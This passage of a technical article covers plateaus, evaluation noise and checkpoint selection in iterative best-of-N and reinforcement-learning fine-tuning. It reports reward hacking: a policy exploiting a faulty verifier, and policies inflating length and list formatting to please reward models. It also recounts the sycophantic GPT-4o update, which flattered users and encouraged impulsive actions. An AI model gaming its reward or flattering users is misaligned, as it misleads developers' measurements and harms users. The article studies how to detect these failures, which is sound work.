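2. A reward model scored the answers, and a new answer replaced the existing one if it scored higher.
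3. Kwai trained a new starting model on the updated data.
4. The second stage of reinforcement learning used only questions that this model answered correctly some of the time.

In a test that started from an earlier version of Keye-VL, the extra cycle raised the average score on mathematics benchmarks from 60.37 to 62.24.

The gain of 1.87 points may not come from selection alone, because the better model also had more training than the comparison model, which had only one stage of reinforcement learning. There was only one extra cycle, so the result cannot show when the gains would have run out.

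Training on the updated answers had mixed effects even before the second stage of reinforcement learning. It raised the average on OpenCompass, a collection of vision-language benchmarks, from 75.32 to 76.33, but scores on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, fell from 68.33 to 67.78.

### Do gains really end after three to five rounds?

Zeng and colleagues describe three to five rounds as the usual limit, but many of the runs above peaked after one or two. RAFT, however, took 10 to 18 rounds, and B-STaR was still improving slightly in its ninth.

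Much of this disagreement comes from what counts as a round:

| Run | Training in one round |
|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues (RAFT) | Two passes over 2,048 winning answers |
| Zeng and colleagues (B-STaR) | 500 gradient steps |
| Chen and colleagues | 300 gradient steps on 9,600 pairs |
| Singh and colleagues, MATH | Up to about 50,000 correct solutions, starting from the base model |
| Ahuja and colleagues | One pass over a new set of pairs |

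The figure for MATH assumes ten solutions to each of the roughly 5,000 problems that the model solved at least once. The true number is probably lower, but a single round could still have included more answers than the 36,864 that RAFT's longest run used over 18 rounds. A method run for three rounds can therefore involve more training than one run for 18.

Papers also differ in where they start counting rounds and what they count as one. Chen and colleagues started after one round of DPO on existing preference data, so they treat their second round as equivalent to a third iteration elsewhere. *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a model to write formal specifications for programs, counts three rounds of expert iteration, but the first two sampled from the same policy, which changed only before the third. Since a round normally includes fine-tuning, this is closer to two rounds than three.

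Many runs also stop after three rounds by design. *S-SPPO* (2026), a variant of SPPO, trained for three rounds and picked the checkpoint to continue from by its win rate as measured by PairRM. A schedule like this gives little evidence of what a fourth round would have done. Where the last score was still the highest, as on MATH or in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the number of rounds is only a lower bound on how long gains can last.

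There is evidence that when each round trains heavily on the same kind of prompts, most of the benchmark gain often comes in the first two or three rounds, and more training can undo some of it. But three to five rounds is not a natural limit that a developer can use to decide when to stop. The number of different prompts, selected answers and gradient steps is more useful for comparing two runs than the number of rounds.

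## How to detect a plateau from reward and benchmarks together

The number of rounds is a poor guide to whether a run has finished, so a developer has to measure the run itself. At minimum, this means plotting curves of proxy reward and benchmark scores. A few extra measurements that take little compute help explain why either curve goes flat.

### What to measure after every round

A developer can hold out a few hundred prompts from training and sample, say, 16 answers to each after every round. The temperature and length limit for these samples should stay the same even if the training settings change. The developer should also take the same measurements on the starting policy to provide a baseline.

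| Measurement | How to compute it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean proxy reward | Average score on the held-out prompts | Whether the gains carry over to new prompts |
| Headroom | Average best-of-N score minus average score | How much another round of selection could gain |
| Reward spread | Standard deviation of the scores for each prompt, averaged over prompts | Whether the reward model still separates the answers |
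| KL divergence | Average of log(π_new(y) / π_start(y)) over the new policy's answers | Whether training is still changing the policy |
| Entropy or diversity | Entropy per word, or the number of distinct correct solutions | Whether rarer good answers are disappearing |
| Length and format | Average length, share of answers with lists, share cut off at the limit | Surface features that reward models tend to overrate |
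| Second reward model | Average score on the same answers | Errors peculiar to the first reward model |
| Several held-out benchmarks | Accuracy or win rate | Gains and losses that the reward does not cover |

Headroom is probably the most useful addition. When the mean reward is flat, near-zero headroom means the sampled answers score too similarly for selection to help much. If headroom is still large, selection is finding better answers, but fine-tuning isn't teaching the model to produce them more often. Meta's comparison of maximum and median rewards for Llama 2 served a similar purpose.

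Reward spread can't replace headroom. With a right-or-wrong reward and N = 8, prompts with 90% and 10% success rates both have a reward standard deviation of 0.3, but headroom is 0.10 at 90% and 0.47 at 10%.

When the reward is flat, KL divergence helps show whether the policy is still changing. If the divergence has also stopped growing, the policy has stopped changing. If it keeps growing, training is still changing the policy in ways that the reward model does not score, and the developer should check for lost skills.

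Average accuracy can rise while the policy becomes a worse source of samples. Wang (2025) gives an extreme example in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Policy A solves every problem 10% of the time, while policy B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, so their average accuracies are 10% and 50%. With a perfect checker, best-of-8 selection would raise A to 57% and leave B at 50%. A developer can detect this difference with pass@K or B-STaR's counts of distinct solutions. For open-ended text, they can compare whole sets of answers with a statistic such as maximum mean discrepancy.

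Format counts can help identify the cause of a plateau. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a loop in which an AI agent studies a model's failures, adds training data and fine-tunes the model again. Two of its long-document benchmarks stalled early, and 31% of the answers were too long to finish within the limit. The agent traced this to new training examples that, unlike the original data, lacked written reasoning. After it regenerated them with reasoning, the share of overlong answers fell to 8%, and the two scores rose from 87.2 to 90.3 and from 66 to 69.

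### What a second reward model can reveal

The second reward model scores the same answers but plays no part in selecting training data. Its score will normally rise more slowly than the first model's, even when nothing is wrong. In the earlier example with equal variances for quality and error, each extra point of proxy reward contained only half a point of quality. If the second model's errors are independent of the first's, its score rises by that half point. The slower rise is harmless while the ratio of the second model's gain to the first's stays steady, but a falling ratio is a warning because less of the new reward is showing up in the second score.

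Reward models' scores also differ before the policy is trained. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained on the same data scored the same answers differently, with an average variance above 4 on each of four test sets. The developer should therefore track how much the scores differ relative to the starting level.

A second reward model with independent errors is hard to find. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each of them five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, but their scores for best-of-n winners differed much more. Reward models from other pretraining runs gave the winners much lower scores than the model that had picked them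 did, while those from the same pretraining run still overrated them. A second reward model built on the same base model is therefore a weak check.

Shared preference data causes a similar problem. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with reinforcement learning, they measured less overoptimization with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data than with a general language model prompted to act as a judge.

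Every reward model in a group shared some errors. About 8% of the answers in one preference dataset were lists, but after training against the average score of five reward models, about half of the policy's answers were lists. In a summarization task, summaries doubled in length. Counting lists and characters would catch both changes even when every reward model gives them high scores.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reached a more optimistic conclusion with five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Using the lowest of the five scores prevented overoptimization in best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, even with a quarter of the training labels wrong. But the same gold reward model labeled the training data and scored the final outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and also inspected the outputs for shared faults, which is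 closer to a developer's situation.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels per question. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, obtained a similar result for reward models, with a group of four worth about 1.5.

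Afrin and Shihab also prove that an error shared by all the judges cannot be detected from their scores alone. If an answer's true quality were lower by some amount and every judge's error higher by the same amount, all the scores would be the same. Detecting such an error requires outside evidence, such as exact answer checks or human ratings. Even 200 blind human comparisons between two checkpoints would help, since the standard error of the win rate is at most 3.5 percentage points.

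### How noise hides a one-point gain

A policy that answers 60% of 500 benchmark questions correctly has a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 2.2 points

If the developer compares two rounds as if they had been tested on separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points. The scores would have to differ by about 6 points to be significant at the 5% level, so a one-point gain, which is five questions, is too small to detect this way.

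**Paired comparison** removes some of this noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing the two checkpoints question by question, so that differences in difficulty largely cancel. If the new checkpoint corrects 40 wrong answers but misses 35 questions the old one got right, the gain is still one point. Its standard error falls to 1.7 points, which is far too large to show that the new checkpoint is better.

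**Repeated sampling** removes more noise. Wang separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the policy's random choice of answers. Sampling K answers per question divides the variance from prediction noise by K but leaves data noise unchanged. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise.

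Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, it becomes

n = 7.85 × (data variance + prediction variance / K) / gain²

The table below assumes 60% accuracy. The paired rows use Wang's rule of thumb that the total paired variance is about p(1 − p), here 0.24, and assume that data noise has half the standard error of prediction noise. This gives variances of 0.048 for data noise and 0.192 for prediction noise.

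| Comparison | Questions needed to detect a 1-point gain | Smallest gain 500 questions can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, 1 answer each | 37,700 | 8.7 points |
| Paired, 1 answer each | 18,800 | 6.1 points |
| Paired, 8 answers each | 5,650 | 3.4 points |
| Paired, 32 answers each | 4,240 | 2.9 points |

Consecutive checkpoints may be more alike than the models behind Wang's rule, so a developer might need fewer questions. The developer can estimate both variances from the first few rounds.

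Averaging over neighboring checkpoints also reduces prediction noise. Wang reanalyzed two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The unpaired comparison showed no meaningful difference between the runs. The difference was 1.7 standard errors with pairing, and 3.5 with both pairing and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints.

Lowering the temperature to make answers repeatable is not a good substitute. Miller shows that it can turn prediction noise into data noise, and taking more samples reduces only prediction noise.

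**Pooling benchmarks** helps when each shows a small gain. Wang recommends dividing each gain by its standard error to get a z-score, then combining the m z-scores as

z_pooled = (z_1 + … + z_m) / √m

Four benchmarks, each with a z-score of 1, give a pooled score of 2, which is just significant. The developer should look at the separate values first, because two large gains and two equally large losses would pool to zero.

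Some errors make results look more certain than they are:

- **Related questions.** Questions about the same passage are not independent. On one reading benchmark, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. In the same way, 16 answers to one prompt do not count as 16 prompts.
- **Many tests.** Five rounds on four benchmarks make 20 comparisons, so on average one will look significant at the 5% level even if nothing changes. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, includes standard corrections for this. The strictest step of one of them, Holm's method, would require a p-value below 0.0025 here.
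- **Training luck.** Fine-tuning twice on the same data gives different policies. On one benchmark, Wang found that models differing only in their training seed showed more significant differences than chance would explain. Repeating one round with a new seed gives a rough idea of this variation.

A gain that is too small to detect is not evidence of a plateau. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests, which fix in advance how small a change must be to count as no change. Suppose the limit is one point, and a benchmark with 500 questions and eight answers per question shows a gain of 0.2 points with a standard error of 1.2 points. The upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is then 2.2 points. The developer can rule out a larger gain, but can't yet call the curve flat because 2.2 points is above the limit.

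The same work runs a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If the test shows significant differences too often, the error bars are too small. This problem may be common. The work cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

### Stopping rules

RAFT's rule of stopping after three rounds at roughly the same reward costs little, but it needs a definition of "roughly the same".

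Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, instead stop a run after two consecutive falls in its benchmark score and keep the best checkpoint. They tested this rule in a simulator, where 60% of the reinforcement learning runs overoptimized and the rest kept improving:

| Stopping rule | Overoptimizing runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two benchmark declines in a row | 99.3% | 1.5% |
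| Training loss improves by less than 2% over three checkpoints | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point, at 50% or 65% of planned training | 100% | 64.5% |

Training loss did badly because it levelled off at about the same time in both kinds of run. The near-perfect result for benchmark declines is less convincing, because the simulated curves had a clear peak followed by a fall, which is the pattern the rule detects. Real curves are often almost flat. On a flat curve with independent noise, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order, and a series of five scores contains such a sequence 42% of the time. A developer using this rule could easily stop a run that is still improving slowly.

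In the simulator, testing after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned compute, while testing after every 30% saved less than 1%. A best-of-N run with long rounds may therefore need benchmark tests within each round.

*Sage-Evolve-Preview* uses a trailing window of smoothed gains. After each iteration, it divides the change in score by the amount of training data added, in units of 10,000 examples, and updates a running average:

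smoothed gain = 0.3 × latest gain + 0.7 × previous smoothed gain

It declares a plateau when the smoothed gain has stayed below 0.1 points for three iterations in a row.

These settings may not suit other runs. Suppose each round adds 10,000 examples and the scores rise by 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 points. If the average starts at the first gain, it is still 0.22 after the last one, and the rule would stop the run only after five more rounds without any gain. If each round added 100,000 examples instead, the smoothed gain would start at 0.07, and the rule would stop the run after three rounds, while the score was still rising. The threshold should also reflect the benchmark's noise, since 0.1 points is half a question on a 500-question test.

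A simple alternative is to compare the latest round with the one three rounds earlier. If the policy gains one point per round, the difference is three points while the noise stays the same. With eight answers per question, detecting a three-point difference takes about 630 questions, instead of 5,650 for a one-point difference.

A reward-hacking detector can also signal when to stop training. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping reinforcement learning this way gave higher win rates, as judged by GPT-4, than training to the end with a standard reward model, with or without a KL penalty.

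### A plateau that one average score concealed

*Sage-Evolve-Preview* describes a run in which the plateau rule fired while the model was still doing badly on one part of the benchmark. The benchmark, LongBench v2, has 503 multiple-choice questions about long documents. The agent saw only the overall score, which rose from 53.4 to 55.0 over seven iterations. It tried different data mixtures, more data of the same kind, a lower learning rate and longer training. The last two iterations both scored 55.0, which triggered the rule.

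Splitting the score by input length, in tokens, gave a different picture:

| Input length | Share of test | Share of training data | Score at plateau | Score after the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 32,000 | 35% | 85% | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| 32,000–128,000 | 40% | 12% | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Over 128,000 | 25% | 3% | 36.8 | 39.4 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 55.0 | 55.7 |

The policy did worst on the longest inputs, which made up a quarter of the test but only 3% of the training data. Many of its answers to those questions also ran out of space. The agent then added training examples longer than 128,000 tokens, and most of the improvement came from that group.

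The evidence for the diagnosis is stronger than the evidence for the improvement. The 31-point difference between the shortest and longest inputs is more than five standard errors. The rise from 36.8 to 39.4 is about three questions out of 126, or roughly one standard error even after allowing for pairing and the four answers sampled per question. After further steps that added harder questions and related tasks, the score reached 58.1. Across eight benchmarks, loops that could change what they examined averaged 73.7, and loops that saw only the overall score averaged 66.4.

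The loop did not use best-of-N selection, so a stalled best-of-N run might not recover in the same way. But averaging can hide a weak group of prompts in any run, and splitting existing scores by length, topic or difficulty can reveal it without new samples.

### Reading the two curves together

A flat benchmark curve may be due to the benchmark itself. If 4% of the answer key is wrong, even a perfect policy will score about 96%. Such ceilings are common, and *Sage-Evolve-Preview* cites a survey in which nearly half of the benchmarks had saturated. Adding harder questions can test for a ceiling, and *Sage-Evolve-Preview* picks the hardest group that a separate reference model still solves 20 to 60% of the time.

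The benchmark may also measure something that the reward model does not reward. To check this without training, the developer can sample eight answers to each benchmark question and have the reward model choose one. If the chosen answers are no more accurate than randomly chosen ones, the reward model does not help pick correct answers on that benchmark, at least for the current policy. If they are more accurate but the benchmark score has not risen over several rounds, the problem lies in fine-tuning or in the choice of training prompts. Running the check on the starting policy too shows whether the reward model was ever useful for that benchmark.

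The table applies when the developer has already ruled out noise as far as the budget allows and has not used the benchmark to choose checkpoints. Choosing checkpoints by their benchmark scores would bias those scores upward.

| Proxy reward | Benchmarks | Likely causes | Next measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Real improvement, or training prompts that resemble the benchmark | New benchmark questions. A gain that disappears on them was overfitting. |
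| Up | Flat | Benchmark ceiling, a benchmark that does not measure what the reward rewards, or early overoptimization | Harder questions for a ceiling, then the best-of-8 check for a mismatch. Blind human comparisons on the reward's own prompts can reveal overoptimization. |
| Up | Down | Overoptimization, or loss of a skill that the reward does not cover | Human ratings on the reward's own prompts. They fall with overoptimization but can hold steady if the loss is elsewhere. |
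| Flat | Up | Reward model near its ceiling, or learning that the reward does not score | Reward spread and the share of tied answers. Many ties at the top suggest a ceiling. |
| Flat | Flat | No differences left to select, failed fine-tuning, or gains and losses that cancel | Headroom. If it is near zero, selection has run out; if it is large, compare rewards on training and held-out prompts. Split both scores by group to find cancelling changes. |
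| Flat | Down | Overfitting to repeated prompts, loss of variety, or forgetting | Reward on training prompts against held-out ones for overfitting, pass@K for lost variety, and separate benchmark scores for forgotten skills. |

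## Why the checkpoint with the highest reward may not be the best

A run usually leaves one checkpoint, or saved copy of the policy, per round, and the developer has to pick one at the end. The checkpoint with the highest proxy reward may not be the best, for two reasons. Its measured reward may be high by chance, which is a random error, or the reward model may overrate the kind of answer that late checkpoints give, which is a systematic error. Testing on more prompts reduces the random error but not the systematic one.

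### Part of the winner's lead is luck

Suppose a run leaves ten checkpoints whose true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The developer measures each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 2 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²) = 2.24 points. The highest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the checkpoint with the highest score appears to be about 3.4 points better than the average checkpoint.

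True quality accounts for only a fifth of the variance in the scores, 1/(1 + 4). On average, therefore, only a fifth of the top-scoring checkpoint's lead reflects higher quality, or about 0.7 points. The checkpoint with the highest true quality of the ten would be 1.54 points above average, so choosing by score captures less than half of the possible gain.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for how far the winner's score overstates its quality:

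overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ_K

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from true quality, and κ_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. Any error shared by all the candidates is added to the formula's result. In the example, the formula gives 0.8 × 2.24 × 1.54, or about 2.75 points.

If all the error comes from the choice of prompts and the randomness of the answers, four times as many prompts halve it:

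| Evaluation prompts | Standard deviation of error | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's expected true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 2 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 times as many | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 16 times as many | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Assuming independent errors is pessimistic if every checkpoint answers the same prompts, because an unusually hard set of prompts lowers all the scores together and leaves their order mostly unchanged. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) studied automated machine learning, where software tries many models on one dataset, and compared the best test score with the test score of the model that separate validation data would have picked. The difference reached 0.27 accuracy points, while a bound based on each model's full standard error allowed 1.30. The 2 points in the example should therefore represent only the part of the error that differs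 between checkpoints.

*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows that this kind of bias builds up while the candidates are close together and becomes negligible once one has a clear lead. This is a problem on a plateau, where neighboring checkpoints may be so similar that no clear leader emerges from a test of practical size.

The problem remains even if a developer compares only two checkpoints at a time. Suppose the developer keeps a new round only if it scores higher than the last one. If a round actually lowers accuracy by 1 point, and the change is measured with a standard error of 1 point, the round will still look like an improvement 16% of the time, with an average apparent gain of about half a point.

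The stopping rule from Zhang and colleagues has a related weakness. In their simulator, at least 91% of the runs it stopped were overoptimizing, even with noisy benchmark scores. But the rule then keeps the checkpoint with the best score, which is still likely to be too high.

### Proxy reward favors late checkpoints

Systematic error behaves differently, because it can grow with every round. In this invented example, the proxy reward is true quality plus the reward model's average error on that checkpoint's answers:

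| Round | True quality | Average error | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

True quality peaks in round 4 and then falls. Gold reward also peaked partway through the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Proxy reward keeps rising after round 4 because its error grows faster than true quality falls. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward will choose round 6, whose true quality is no better than round 2's. Measuring proxy reward on more prompts would make that choice more certain, because it reduces sampling noise but not the proxy's error.

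*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a faulty automatic checker supplied the reward for GRPO training. On test problems, the share of answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Anyone choosing between the first and last checkpoints by reward would therefore have picked the far less accurate one. All five training seeds moved in the same direction. The starting policy had already learned to exploit the checker, since more than half of its accepted answers were wrong, so most runs should be less extreme.

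In their 2023 translation experiments with ReST, Gulcehre and colleagues compared the reward model with human judgment. They showed raters a source sentence with two translations, one from the supervised starting model and one from a ReST variant, and had them score each from 0 to 6. Every variant clearly beat the starting model, but the raters ranked the variants in a different order than the reward model did.

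The second Grow step raised the average reward by 5.3 points on German-to-English translation, but human raters did not favor it. Among the training losses, plain fine-tuning earned the highest rewards, but a variant with a penalty for moving away from the original policy also did well with the raters. The reward model was therefore good for judging whether training had helped, but poor for choosing the best variant.

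Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the reward model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the translations the reward model was trained on. They also noticed that repeating a sentence sometimes raised its score. Within each Improve step, they kept the checkpoint with the highest reward, which gave such errors another chance to affect the result. However, the human evaluation compared differently trained variants, not successive checkpoints from a single run.

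### Later candidates in RSIBench-Data

A developer can avoid the reward model's errors by choosing a checkpoint by its benchmark score instead, but luck still affects the choice. In *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), four AI agents wrote training data for a 35-billion-parameter model. Each agent worked on six benchmarks, for a total of 24 settings. In every attempt, the agent submitted a dataset, a fixed service fine-tuned the base model on it, and the agent received a benchmark score and records of the model's mistakes before trying again.

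The scores that guided the choice of candidate therefore came from benchmarks rather than a learned reward model. Every attempt also restarted from the base model, so later candidates were not further-trained versions of earlier ones.

A later candidate beat the first in 14 of the 24 settings. In 23 settings the agent kept going after reaching its best score, and it finished with a lower score in 18 of them and the same score in the other 5.

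The figure of 18 out of 23 shows that taking the last candidate would usually have been a mistake, but it is less serious than it sounds. By definition, no attempt can beat a run's best score, and an agent may be more likely to stop after a disappointing attempt than after a new best score.

The first candidate was the best in 42% of settings. Runs had a median of 4.5 valid candidates, so if order made no difference, the first would be the best about 20–25% of the time. This comparison is rough because the number of candidates ranged from 2 to 15, but it suggests that feedback often failed to make later attempts better.

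Continuing still helped occasionally. On AIME 2026, a set of competition math problems, one agent's candidates scored below 15% for eight valid attempts before one scored 55%.

Meng and colleagues also retested the chosen candidates. In the 12 settings they examined, every agent had picked a top-scoring candidate, and the new scores differed from the old ones by an average of 3.89 points. One candidate fell from 64% to 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while another rose from 48.3% to 53.3% on AIME. Both tests used the same tasks, so the differences came from running the model again. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore do not measure performance on new tasks.

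### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

A developer can try to avoid systematic error by starting with a more accurate reward model. Reward model benchmarks test how often a model gives the highest score to the best of several answers. Whether a high benchmark score leads to a better policy depends on how the developer uses the reward model.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, found that its ranking of reward models correlated only weakly with their ranking by best-of-N results, at 0.26. The correlation was 0.37 for policies trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Two other benchmarks of personal preferences had correlations of at most 0.14.

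*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a much closer connection for best-of-N. The study used each of 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers per prompt on seven tasks. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

This test left the policy unchanged. The reward model's accuracy mattered much less when Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO, using 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 that a comparable model reached with DPO. Some of the most accurate reward models gave poor results because they came from a different model family than the policy or were trained on different prompts.

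Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint from each PPO run. Their results show how good the best checkpoint was, but not whether the reward model would have identified it.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the difference between the two uses. The paper proves that this kind of reinforcement learning is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to the policy's likely answers, even if it ranks them perfectly. One experiment compared five trained reward models with an artificial one that ranked answers exactly as the gold reward did but gave them closer scores. After one pass through the data, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the reward model's scores, but at −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own answers.

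That correlation is negative partly because it includes the artificial reward model. The result does not carry over to best-of-N selection, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. In longer runs with the trained reward models, gold reward levelled off sooner than when training on the gold reward itself, and sometimes fell.

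Their measurements also show why a reward model's published accuracy can mislead. A reward model trained only on existing comparisons correctly ranked 76% of pairs of that kind, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy. Repeated best-of-N training changes the policy every round, so even accuracy measured on the starting policy's answers can soon be out of date.

### Good test results and a bad release

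On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training used reinforcement learning with several reward signals. This was not a best-of-N run, but OpenAI chose the model much as one chooses a checkpoint.

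*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose a new version of ChatGPT. Engineers made many candidates, kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users. One candidate, called HH internally, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, but the company released it.

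The A/B test probably shared some of the bias introduced in training, and adding more users would not have fixed that. The update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favor agreeable answers. Its A/B tests also look at these ratings, along with users' preferences and how often they use the product. The company had no separate test for sycophancy before release.

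Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for tone had created a Slack channel to discuss that problem. OpenAI now says it will block releases over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. Going back one version only partly solved the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was also sycophantic, so an earlier checkpoint may have the same fault to a lesser degree.

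### How a benchmark becomes another proxy

A held-out benchmark is no longer independent evidence once the developer uses it to choose checkpoints, sampling temperatures or training data. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, but random error makes their benchmark scores vary between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest score will be about 2.8 points too high on average.

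Public leaderboards show the same effect. On Chatbot Arena, people vote between anonymous answers from two models, and the site uses the votes to rank models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. To measure the benefit of multiple entries, the researchers submitted two identical copies of their own model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked in between. The difference was well within the margin of error, so publishing only the higher score would have moved the model up several places by luck alone.

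Repeatedly choosing checkpoints by benchmark score can also add a systematic error. If a benchmark rewards a certain answer format or has mistakes in its answer key, the chosen checkpoints will tend to be those that fit these quirks. When the next round starts from the chosen checkpoint, the policy keeps that fit. Best-of-N training can introduce the same kind of error when it selects answers by reward.

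Training on data similar to a benchmark's can raise scores on it much more than it improves general ability. In the same study of Chatbot Arena, raising the share of Arena data in the fine-tuning mixture from 0 to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. Choosing among checkpoints is a much weaker form of optimization than training, so it should distort scores less.

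### Ways to choose a checkpoint

No selection method removes both kinds of error cheaply.

| Method | Extra cost | Error it mainly reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate validation reward model | Scoring the saved answers again | Systematic | May share the first model's errors |
| Human comparison of a shortlist | Hundreds of judgments | Systematic | Misses small differences and leaves out other checkpoints |
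| Untouched final benchmark | Questions set aside until the end | Bias in the reported score | Does not improve the choice itself |
| Earliest checkpoint within one standard error of the top | Almost none | Some of both | Can give up real gains |
| Averaging checkpoint weights | Little computing, plus a new evaluation | Random variation between checkpoints | Can preserve errors that the checkpoints share |

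Using a validation reward model takes little extra work because the developer can reuse answers from earlier tests. With ten checkpoints, 500 prompts and 16 answers per prompt, the model scores 80,000 answers that nobody has to read. The second reward model used to monitor the run can also serve as the validation model, with the same limits on its independence. If its score peaks in round 4 while the original reward rises until round 6, the round 4 checkpoint belongs on the shortlist.

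People can then compare the three finalists. With 200 comparisons for each of the three pairs, they would make 600 judgments, which takes 30 hours at three minutes each. Comparing all ten checkpoints this way would take 9,000 judgments and 450 hours. The raters should see prompts like those users will send, and they should be able to report problems that the rating form doesn't ask about, since the GPT-4o testers' objection turned out to matter.

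A final benchmark gives an unbiased score for the chosen checkpoint if its tasks played no part in the choice. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) splits a benchmark's tasks at random, picks the winner on one half and scores it on the other. This makes the selection noisier, since using half as many tasks increases the selection bias by a factor of about √2, or 41%. The second half can also be used only once, because if the developer tries another checkpoint after a disappointing result, that half has become part of the selection process.

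When the leading scores are nearly equal, a useful rule is to choose the earliest checkpoint within one standard error of the top score. Suppose six rounds score 58.0, 60.5, 61.8, 62.4, 62.9 and 62.1 on a benchmark, with a standard error of 1.2 points. Round 5 has the highest score, but the rule selects round 3, the earliest round within 1.2 points of it. That checkpoint has had less optimization against the reward model and probably less time to lose other skills. But if the rise from round 3 to round 5 is real, the developer gives up about a point.

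This rule should use benchmark or human scores, not the proxy reward. With thousands of prompts, the standard error of the proxy reward can be so small that only the last checkpoint qualifies. In the earlier six-round example, the rule would still select round 6 if the standard error were 0.1.

Another method needs only the training logs. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) scores each checkpoint by its average reward on the training samples where the model was most uncertain. In the paper's experiments, this matched or outperformed selection using validation data. With a learned reward model, it could fail in the same way as the ordinary average, because both would rely on the same flawed reward model.

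Averaging avoids choosing a single winner by combining the parameters of several checkpoints into one model. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six checkpoints from pre-training, with more weight on the later ones, and says that the result was consistently stronger than any of the six. Other evidence is less favorable:

- *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that averaging helped during most of pre-training, but that the advantage had almost disappeared by the end, after the learning rate had fallen. Its comparison also used the best of three averages at each point, which gave averaging a small advantage from luck.
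- *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compared 22 averaged models with the best single checkpoint and did not find averaging to be a decisive source of extra ability.

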